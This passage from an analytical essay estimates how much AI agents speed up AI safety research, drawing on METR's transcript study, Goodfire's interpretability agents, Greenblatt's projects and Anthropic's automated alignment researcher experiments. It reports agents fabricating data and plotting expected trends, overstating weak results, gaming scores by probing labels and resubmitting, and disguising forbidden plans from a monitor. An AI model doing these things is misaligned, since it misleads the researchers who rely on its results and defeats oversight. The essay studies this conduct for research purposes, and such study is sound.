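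The differences can be as large within one person's week. Alex Turner spends six hours coding on an empirical day, which is a coding share of about 70% and gives an uplift of 4.3x. This model would give no uplift for a theory day with no coding.

The formula uses the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Using today's share instead could give a badly wrong answer, because a researcher who used to code for half the day may now code for a sixth of the day or nearly all of it, depending on σ. Code output may also grow by different amounts on different projects. A theorist who used to write almost no code could easily produce fifty times as much, but most of it might be toy simulations that don't affect the argument.

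### From faster researchers to faster progress

Progress also depends on computing power. In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's productivity claim, Greenblatt offers a rule of thumb for progress in AI methods at a large company:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means serial labor acceleration, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. If compute stays fixed, 2.83x labor gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77x, progress. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x labor gives 1.66x progress.

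In practice, compute is growing too. Kwa says it triples every year, which under this rule would raise research effort by about 1.6x a year even if staff got no faster. If a laboratory credited AI assistance with the whole difference between this year's progress and last year's, it would wrongly include the effect of its added compute.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too, with compute making up the rest. The choice makes a big difference:

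| Labor exponent | Research progress from 2.83x labor | Labor needed to double research progress | Labor needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 10x | 21x |

The last column is higher because Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods. The other third comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers don't affect.

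Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling its overall progress this way would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was the 4x from its staff survey, the requirement would be 40x. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate and puts the requirement at about 5x.

In Greenblatt's formula, a requirement of 40x implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, which is below the plausible range. But Anthropic may not have believed that 4x was its true labor acceleration. If the true figure was 1.55x, as Greenblatt guesses, the requirement would be ten times that, or 15.5x, which implies an exponent of about a third. The dispute may therefore be partly about what the survey measured. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its estimate.

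Anthropic reported in its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still saw no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. Kwa's estimate is consistent with that, because by Greenblatt's method, 2.5x labor would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.4x.

### Choosing an exponent for a safety team

Greenblatt's exponents describe companies that spend enormous sums on experiments, so a safety team needs to estimate its own exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. If an organization divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training leading models went to researchers' pay, which suggests a labor exponent near the bottom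 of Greenblatt's range.

A nonprofit that spends 80% of its research budget on people and 20% on compute would have a labor exponent of 0.8, so 2.83x labor would give it about 2.3x progress. The shortcut works less well for a team that can't move money between staff and chips, such as a safety team inside an AI company that gets a fixed allocation of compute.

It also works only for moderate changes, unless labor and compute replace each other as the Cobb-Douglas function assumes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

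Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers could make up for scarce compute fairly easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Their second model, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, gave an elasticity of about zero. With Greenblatt's weights, 2.83x labor gives 1.9x progress if the first elasticity is right, and no extra progress if the second is.

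The data can't show which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. For safety research, which model fits better depends partly on whether an experiment needs a very large AI model. A new test for deception might work on a small one, but a team studying behavior that appears only in the largest AI models has to use those.

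### What limits safety research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around a shortage of compute, and many safety teams could use them too. They include learning more from small experiments, making experiments more efficient and moving to approaches that rely less on compute. But some safety work needs a lot of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have said that finding every concept a model represents would probably take much more compute than training the model did.

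Safety teams inside companies also have to compete for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 5% of its compute to safety, 50% to improving its models and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions rather than data, but if AI makes the safety staff three times faster, any extra chips for their experiments still have to come from customers or other research.

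A project that gains more from faster coding may not progress much faster overall if it also depends more on compute. Suppose the conceptual project in the earlier table needs no compute, so its 1.5x labor gives 1.5x progress. If the engineering-heavy project has a labor exponent of only 0.3, its 5.3x labor gives about 1.6x progress. The engineering-heavy team would feel far more productive than the conceptual team, but the two projects would speed up by almost the same amount.

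Human review can limit the speedup more than the Cobb-Douglas formula implies. Suppose a fifth of a project's time goes to checking results, and every result needs as much checking as before. If everything else becomes four times faster, the project becomes 2.5 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/4)), compared with three times under Cobb-Douglas. Even if everything else took no time, the project could be only five times faster.

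Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. Some evaluation work is like this, because a program can check whether an agent completed a task. It is much harder to confirm that a model is honest when nobody is watching, or that an interpretability result explains what the model is doing.

AI could take over some of the checking, but this might weaken people's ability to check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that as automated checks improve, people are rewarded less for being good at checking, though catching some plausible but false claims may still take human judgment. An organization could then catch fewer errors with the same number of reviewers. The evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish the same effect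 in AI safety.

Safety researchers seem to worry most about the limit set by judgment about what to study. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is quickly automating technical execution. The main bottleneck in alignment, in Africa's view, is turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which directions matter. Africa argues that AI can suggest precise questions but can't yet judge whether they capture the original concern. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

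*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, also disputes that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. If these arguments are right, extra code adds little to conceptual projects, and even the 1.5x in the table could be too high.

Judgment also limits other AI research. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two of them thought producing ideas was easy and the hard part was telling good ones from bad. Another expected human time, now a key constraint, to stop being one once AI passes a certain threshold.

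So it isn't obvious whether safety research will gain more or less from AI than other AI research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of research on making AI more capable will get a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety do. It also describes the opposite scenario, in which a shortage of compute holds back that research while AI solves key problems in alignment theory and interpretability. Both outcomes are consistent with the formulas above, which depend on exponents and elasticities that none of these works measured for safety teams.

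Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could easily get rough numbers by asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. A safety organization could do the same. If a research lead answers 1.6x for researchers and 1.1x for compute, the labor exponent is about 0.7 and the compute exponent about 0.14. If the answer for doubling both is much more than 1.76x (1.6 × 1.1), the two inputs depend on each other more than Cobb-Douglas assumes. A safety team could also ask about doubling the time its senior staff have for reviewing results, since adding researchers or compute wouldn't necessarily increase that time.

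## Looking for data from safety teams themselves

The formulas for research speedup would be more useful if someone had measured their inputs on safety teams. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They suggested that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If a model's score on an honesty test improves, the model may have become more honest or better at hiding its misbehavior.

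Researchers who use AI agents to do alignment work face the same difficulty. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) write that automation may bring aligned AI sooner, but that whether it does is "hard to measure".

AI companies may know more than they publish. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

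The most direct evidence on safety work comes from at most a few dozen people: METR's staff, people at an interpretability company, and individual researchers who described their own projects. None of it includes a randomized comparison, so even the best of it is only moderately strong.

### METR's transcript study

METR mainly does evaluations, so its staff count as a safety team here. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. The range of 1.5x to 13x mentioned earlier comes from this study.

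Deng calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day. This is the estimated time the day's tasks would have taken without AI, divided by the time the person spent on them with AI.

Deng measured the time with AI by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window counted once, however many agents the person was using. Someone who typed messages in 18 windows therefore had three hours of time with AI.

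Deng estimated the time without AI in two steps. First, GPT-4o summarized what the agent had done after each message but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript, judged which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same output. Deng told it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. If GPT-5 estimated that three hours with Claude Code had produced twelve hours' worth of work, the factor for that day was 4x.

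The ten-minute windows can bias the factor in either direction. A message that takes a few seconds to type counts as ten minutes, which lowers the factor. Half an hour of reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero, which raises it. The second error could be large for safety researchers who study a result carefully before they reply.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one person estimated another eight from the finished pull requests and the issues they addressed. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the judge's estimates did separate long tasks from short ones. However, the judge gave a longer time than the person did in most of the 34 cases,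 and a high correlation doesn't rule out this kind of bias. If the judge doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but every time savings factor would double.

### Why the transcript figures are probably too high

Deng calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on uplift, meaning the true gain is very likely lower but could occasionally be higher. One reason is the judge, which tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it couldn't detect when one session undid another's work or retried something that had already failed.

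Task substitution is another reason. One staff member labeled eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them were work they wouldn't have done without AI. By hand, that work would have taken about 47% of the time needed for all eight. If the same share applied to someone with a factor of 4x, and the extra work had no value, the gain on the remaining work would be about 2.1x.

Some of the largest savings look like Cadillac tasks. The highest factor for a single transcript was 196x. The user typed two messages asking an agent to compare 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that this would have taken a person about 13 hours (785 minutes). Without an agent, most people would probably have compared three or four tools and picked one.

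Over a few days, Deng also asked several staff members how many times faster they had finished their Claude Code work than they would have without it. Every answer was below the estimate from that person's transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. People usually overstate their own speedup, so this is fairly good evidence that the transcript figures are too high. But METR's staff know this tendency unusually well and may have lowered their answers to correct for it.

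### From coding hours to a whole day

The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. The researcher described earlier, who works 4x faster during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings, comes from Deng's study. That day's uplift was 2.5x on new tasks (20 hours of work done in eight) and 1.6x on old ones (eight hours of work done in five).

Deng reports how long each person used Claude Code on a typical active day, so we can do the same calculation for METR's staff. For the last two columns of the table, we assume an eight-hour day and no gain from AI outside Claude Code. For the last column, we also assume that people spent the same share of their day on this kind of work before AI.

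| Staff member | Hours a day in Claude Code | Time savings factor | Whole day, new tasks | Whole day, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 11.6x | – | – |
| B | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x | 1.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| D | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| E | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| G | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x | 1.1x |

The median time savings factor among the seven people is 3.9x, but the median uplift for a whole day is 1.9x on new tasks and 1.4x on old ones. The whole-day figures are probably still too high, because they use the judge's estimates and because D and G used Claude Code on only 11 days that month. They could be too low if staff also saved a lot of time with chatbots or other tools, but Deng considers this unlikely for these seven, based on talking to them.

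The calculation doesn't work for A, who used Claude Code for more than eight hours a day. A works very differently from the others, switching often between projects and writing detailed plans so that agents can run for one to three hours or more without help. A often has more than ten terminal windows open to keep track of the agents. Across the seven people, time savings tended to be higher on days with more agents running at once. Deng can't tell whether running more agents caused the savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

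If running several agents helps, METR's randomized trials may have missed some of the gain. Developers in the first trial worked on one task at a time. Deng suggests that future trials let people work on several tasks at once or give them larger ones.

The transcript study is moderately good evidence that AI saved these seven people a lot of time on the coding they gave it, but much weaker evidence about their research as a whole. The transcripts in the 34-case check covered ordinary software work (new features, code exploration, refactoring and bug fixes). Someone planning for a different evaluation team could use the table as a rough guide to what happens when coding takes up only part of the day, but shouldn't assume a typical colleague could reach A's 11.6x.

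METR has since used a similar method on far more data, through a pilot program run by Anthropic. Outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and each group could analyze about 250,000 of them but saw only aggregated results. METR's early results suggest that newer models save people significantly more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's time estimates correlated with measured times from an earlier study of developers, which is a better check than Deng's comparison of one set of estimates with another. However, the conversations came from Claude Code users in general, and METR was still working on its analysis when Anthropic described the program.

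### Why METR's staff report small gains

In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. This is consistent with the time savings of up to 11.6x that METR estimated from transcripts, because the transcripts measure speed on selected tasks, while the survey covered the value of all of a person's work.

METR offers several explanations for the low answers. Its staff know that developers in its first trial overestimated their gains, so they may have lowered their own estimates and made them more accurate. They may also have lowered them too far. Or AI may really help METR's staff less than other respondents, because they do different tasks or find it harder to shift their time to work where AI would add a lot of value. METR leans weakly toward the view that its staff's estimates are more accurate.

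Which explanation is right matters for planning. If METR's staff are more accurate, the survey's typical answers of 1.4x to 2x are too high for everyone, including software engineers. If their tasks are less suited to AI, the survey may be about right for engineers but too high for evaluation teams.

Different response rates could also explain part of the gap. METR's staff were far more likely to respond than the people METR emailed, so the staff who answered probably include more people with no strong feelings about AI. Their answers might therefore be closer to the results of a complete survey of any team.

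This evidence is too weak to show how much METR's staff gain from AI, but it is a reason not to assume that evaluation teams gain more than other technical workers just because they know a lot about AI and write a lot of code.

### Agents that run interpretability experiments

*You and Your Research Agent*, published in October 2025 by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes several months of using AI agents, including Scribe, which the company built to run experiments. Tests can often show whether software written by an agent works, but there is usually no test for whether the conclusion an agent draws from an experiment is true.

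Scribe did some things well. In an early trial, Goodfire gave it a model trained on DNA, a tool for splitting the model's internal activity into separate features, and the genome of *E. coli*. Goodfire told it only to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in a paper, so Goodfire could tell the finding was real.

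In another trial run, Scribe found a way to remove some of an image model's weights so that the model memorized less of its training data. Scribe also ran experiments that people had specified. In one, it took the difference between an image generator's internal activity for smiling and frowning faces and used that difference to change the expressions in new images.

The agents' mistakes usually made results look better than they were. When an agent couldn't fix a bug or download a dataset, it sometimes invented data and plotted the expected trend. Agents described poor results as meaningful, or emphasized the one input in a hundred that had worked. They also accepted impossible results, such as 100% accuracy, that came from errors in their code.

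A simple count of finished experiments would include experiments with wrong results. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher eight hours by hand. With an agent, it takes half an hour to write the instructions and two hours to check the result, and a third of results fail the check and have to be redone. The researcher spends an average of 3.75 hours on each sound result, a speedup of about 2.1x. A researcher who skipped the checks would spend only half an hour per result and appear to work 16 times as fast, but a third of those results would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but any team could collect its own by recording how long each check takes and how many results fail.

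Goodfire found that human checking had become the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. It reduced the problem by having other AI models review the work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same open question, because they tend to try different approaches and because agreement between them is a kind of replication. It is weaker than replication by different people, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

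Goodfire thinks a backlog of unchecked experiments does less damage than a backlog of unchecked software. If nobody understands a large program that an agent wrote, people can't easily fix it or add to it, so they come to depend on agents. An unchecked experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question. This is true as long as researchers don't choose their next experiment based on results they haven't checked.

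The biggest improvement came from letting agents work in a notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps the data and models loaded in between. Without one, an agent that made a trivial error had to restart the whole program and could wait several minutes for a model to reload. A safety team disappointed with its agents may therefore gain a fair amount by changing the setup, without waiting for a better model.

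Goodfire's account is good evidence of how agents can mislead the people using them, but not of how much they speed up research, because Goodfire doesn't report how much time the agents saved or how many of their experiments held up. The agents also ran on models from 2025, and Goodfire expected better models to make many of these mistakes less often.

### How Anthropic's safety staff used Claude

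Front-end development made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's Claude use in Anthropic's August 2025 data and 7.4% of the Post-training team's. Such a small difference is almost no evidence that safety teams use Claude differently from other teams.

The team often used this work to make charts, whose value is hard to judge. Some may be unnecessary, but a good chart may help a safety researcher with thousands of model responses find a pattern they would never have noticed in a spreadsheet. The usage data doesn't show which charts were useful.

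Anthropic interviewed engineers and researchers from across the company, so the interviews only suggest how safety researchers there may have divided their work. One person gave throwaway research code straight to Claude but personally wrote anything conceptually difficult. People preferred to hand over work that was easy to check. If safety researchers did too, they would have delegated less on projects where checking is most of the job. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. The interviews and survey are over a year old, and Claude has improved a great deal since.

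### An estimate that fell when the experiments changed

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is a first-person account by a researcher working on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method meant to break a trained network's weights into simpler parts. The author once thought that speeding up safety research tenfold would need AI capable enough to be very dangerous, but changed their mind after noticing how much of the work didn't need good ideas.

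The team spent most of its time training toy models with many combinations of settings, looking at the results, and then either trying more settings or changing the training method. It was comparing more than 20 versions of the training objective, so there were a huge number of combinations. The author thought that a large group of agents could each repeat this loop a few times and pass the most promising results to a person. With six to twelve months of work on tools, but no better models, the author expected research to go 3x to 5x faster than a year earlier, and perhaps 1.5x to 2x faster than in the most recent month or two.

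Two months later, the author lowered the forecast to between 1.5x and 2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to finish in under an hour now took more than three hours, and their results were harder to interpret. More of the work was thinking carefully about which version of the method made sense. The author still believed the original forecast for the earlier kind of work, but thought it had been a mistake to generalize from it.

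Longer runs alone can explain a large part of such a drop. Suppose each experiment takes 45 minutes to run and 45 minutes for a person to analyze, and an agent cuts the analysis to five minutes. Each round then takes 50 minutes instead of 90, a speedup of 1.8x. If the run takes 210 minutes, the round takes 215 minutes instead of 255, and the speedup is only about 1.2x. Running experiments in parallel would help, but the team would need more computing power and couldn't use one experiment's results to plan the next.

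The lower figure is a forecast of the speedup after another six to twelve months of work on tools, not a measured gain, so the speedup at the time of the update was presumably smaller. The author also expected this project to gain less than most safety research, which is less conceptual. A reader who replied was less optimistic. The reader agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on mindless work, but thought it would be hard to automate and expected to save more time by building better infrastructure than by handing work to agents.

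This is weak evidence of how large the speedup is, since it is one person's impression. It is more convincing about why speedups vary, because the same person worked on the same research agenda both times and could say what had changed. Many safety projects start with toy models and move on to real ones, so a speedup from the first few months shouldn't be applied to the rest of the project.

### Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety projects

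Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes Greenblatt's attempts to get agents to carry out whole safety projects. Greenblatt wrote software that directs a group of agents, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 on its own kept skipping large parts of the work. With this software, agents could complete fairly large pieces of relatively straightforward projects. Each piece might have taken a person without AI between a day and a few weeks.

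The biggest remaining problem was poor judgment. The agents made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. That may be sensible when agent time is cheap, but it makes the amount of work the agents did a poor measure of progress.

Greenblatt gave the same system other kinds of tasks, which makes the account more useful than a report on safety work alone:

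| Type of task | Useful progress, in human working time |
|---|---|
| Large software projects with results that are easy to check | 3 to 12 months |
| Relatively straightforward safety projects | A day to a few weeks |
| Improving something in AI research that was already well optimized | A few days to a bit over a week |

Agents did so well on the software projects because they could write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever failed. A bad decision usually did little harm, since a later test would reveal it. Most research has no such quick test, so a bad decision early in a project can make all the later work useless. This may not be the only reason for the gap in the table. Each software project would have taken a person between 3 and 30 years, so the agents had far more room to make progress than on a small safety project.

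To work out the uplift from automating work that would take a person two weeks, we would need to know how long Greenblatt spent preparing the project, directing the agents and checking the results, and how many attempts failed. The speedup on that work would be 5x if it took two working days of Greenblatt's time, but only 1.25x if it took eight. Most safety projects also contain work that Greenblatt didn't try to hand over. This helps explain why Greenblatt could report automating such large pieces of work and still guess, in Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's productivity claim, that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55x faster overall.

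Greenblatt expected that agents would soon often succeed at automating many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research. Models have improved a lot since, so the lengths in the table are probably out of date. The account is moderately strong evidence that agents could do real parts of a safety project, because Greenblatt tried several kinds of work and reported the failures. It is weak evidence for any particular speedup.

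### Comparing safety teams with other teams

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how quickly they are automating safety research compared with research on making AI more capable. They consider staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks the simplest ways to do this. Randomized trials could also be used, but would take much more effort.

Some companies already collect much of the necessary data. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers' use of agents was growing faster than other teams', and its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers how its researchers use their time and their views on AI. A company that polls its staff would only need to ask which team each person works on and publish the results by team. A ratio between two groups' results would probably reveal little that could help a competitor.

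The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose a company polls 130 people, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and 20 of them work on safety. If answers vary about as much as they seemed to in the earlier poll of 16 staff, the company could only detect a difference of about 30% or more between the safety staff and the rest, which is enough to tell 2x from 3x but not from 2.3x.

Comparing teams, like repeating a survey with the same people, removes some of the bias in self-reports, but only if both teams exaggerate by about the same factor. The example of METR's staff suggests they may not, because safety researchers may know more about the evidence on exaggeration and lower their answers. A company should therefore also compare records of finished work. For instance, an evaluation team could take similar evaluations built before and after it started using coding agents, and compare how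 long each took from the decision to test for a behavior until the team had a test it trusted. Including the time spent checking would keep the team from counting a quick but faulty evaluation as a gain.

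## Judging experiments in which AI agents did the safety research

In some experiments, AI agents known as automated researchers do the safety research themselves. They propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, while people set the problem and decide how to score it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that nine copies of Claude had beaten a human team, which a reader could easily take as evidence of a large speedup.

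These experiments measure how high agents can score on a problem that comes with a way to score solutions. They don't measure how long people would need to do the work with or without AI, so they can't show how much AI speeds it up. To conclude that everyday safety research will go faster, we have to assume that someone has picked a problem worth solving, that a high score means real progress, that the people the agents were compared with had a fair chance, that the agents' methods work on other problems, and that checking those methods takes little human time.

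### Weak-to-strong supervision

The nine agents came from Anthropic's study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, released in April 2026. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. In the study, the weak teacher represents people, and the strong student represents AI systems that may one day be much more capable than people.

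Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the details. The teacher and student were both small open models, and their task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and *C* is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

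Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The agents' score of 0.97 is 4.2 times the researchers' 0.23, but that ratio isn't a speedup, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97. They might have needed another month, or might never have reached it. The agents also spent more time on the problem. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time.

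Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. Some of their methods were simple. One that reached a PGR of 0.75 compared the weak teacher's labels with patterns in the strong model's internal activity and trained only on the half of the examples where the two matched best.

People still influenced the search by giving each agent a different, vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, or somewhat less than 0.7. Agents given more detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, made less progress than agents that could run a small test first and drop an idea if it failed.

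Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on data the agents hadn't worked on, allowing some retuning but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the best human-tuned score. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

Anthropic also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its commercial models. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of drawing out the model's own judgments would have helped.

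The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding data, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

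Agents could submit as many times as they liked, so even the honest ones used the test data to guide their search. The 0.97 is therefore probably a little too high, and the scores on new data are better evidence of what the methods can do.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next experiment was closer to how companies train a model to behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent described its method in a short paper, another AI model checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes.

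Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it scored perfectly on all the others.

| Alignment failure | Example of the behavior | Gap closed | Methods tried |
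|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Treating people differently by group | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% | 209 |
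| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | Making claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 221 |

The agents made progress on all ten, but the amount varied a lot, and the number of attempts doesn't explain the variation. They closed nearly the whole gap on reward hacking after trying 44 methods, but only a quarter of the gap on sycophancy after trying 221.

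These methods held up better on new tests than the April methods did. For every behavior, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior from another, and found improvements in almost every comparison. These gains seem to depend on having several different benchmarks, since the improvement didn't carry over when the agents optimized for only one.

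Anthropic reported that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but its check could miss a fairly large loss. A method usually failed the check only if a capability score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. I doubt a company would release a model with losses that large without looking into them.

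The researchers found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one attempt reached the top three for its behavior, and none became a reported result. However, the monitor that flagged the attempts was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents writing about their cheating in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could do more damage.

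They also ran an early test on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

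The comparison with the released model favors the agents because they were optimizing the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score. That audit covered only ten behaviors, while production training has to deal with many more. The early version had also already received some training on alignment data. The figure of 15,000 measures the amount of training data, not how long people would have taken. Still, this run is more encouraging than the failed test on Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agents could experiment on the large model directly rather than having to transfer a method from a small one.

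Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimize.

### Whether the people had a fair chance

The August study's most quotable result is that, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the proposals of six safety researchers closed an average of 20%.

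The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and someone else then implemented it. They couldn't see a score and try again, as the agents did more than 150 times. A proposal that damaged the model's capabilities scored zero, and its author had no chance to fix it. For three of the seven behaviors for which people submitted ideas, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

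The 20% is also an average over all the human proposals, while the 85% is an average of the best result in each run. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human proposal closed very roughly 60% to 70% of the gap, which is much more impressive for a single attempt than the 20% average.

Picking the best of 150 results also raises the agents' score through luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points above the true value. An error of that size can't explain the whole gap between 85% and 20%, but it could explain a fair amount of the gap between the agents and the best human proposal.

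The human baseline in April was also limited because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark released in October, has a stronger human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight AI research tasks, and only the best attempt on each task counted. They could run experiments, see the results and try again, as the AI models could. The average attempt cost $9,123, mostly in pay at $119 an hour, so it probably took about 75 hours.

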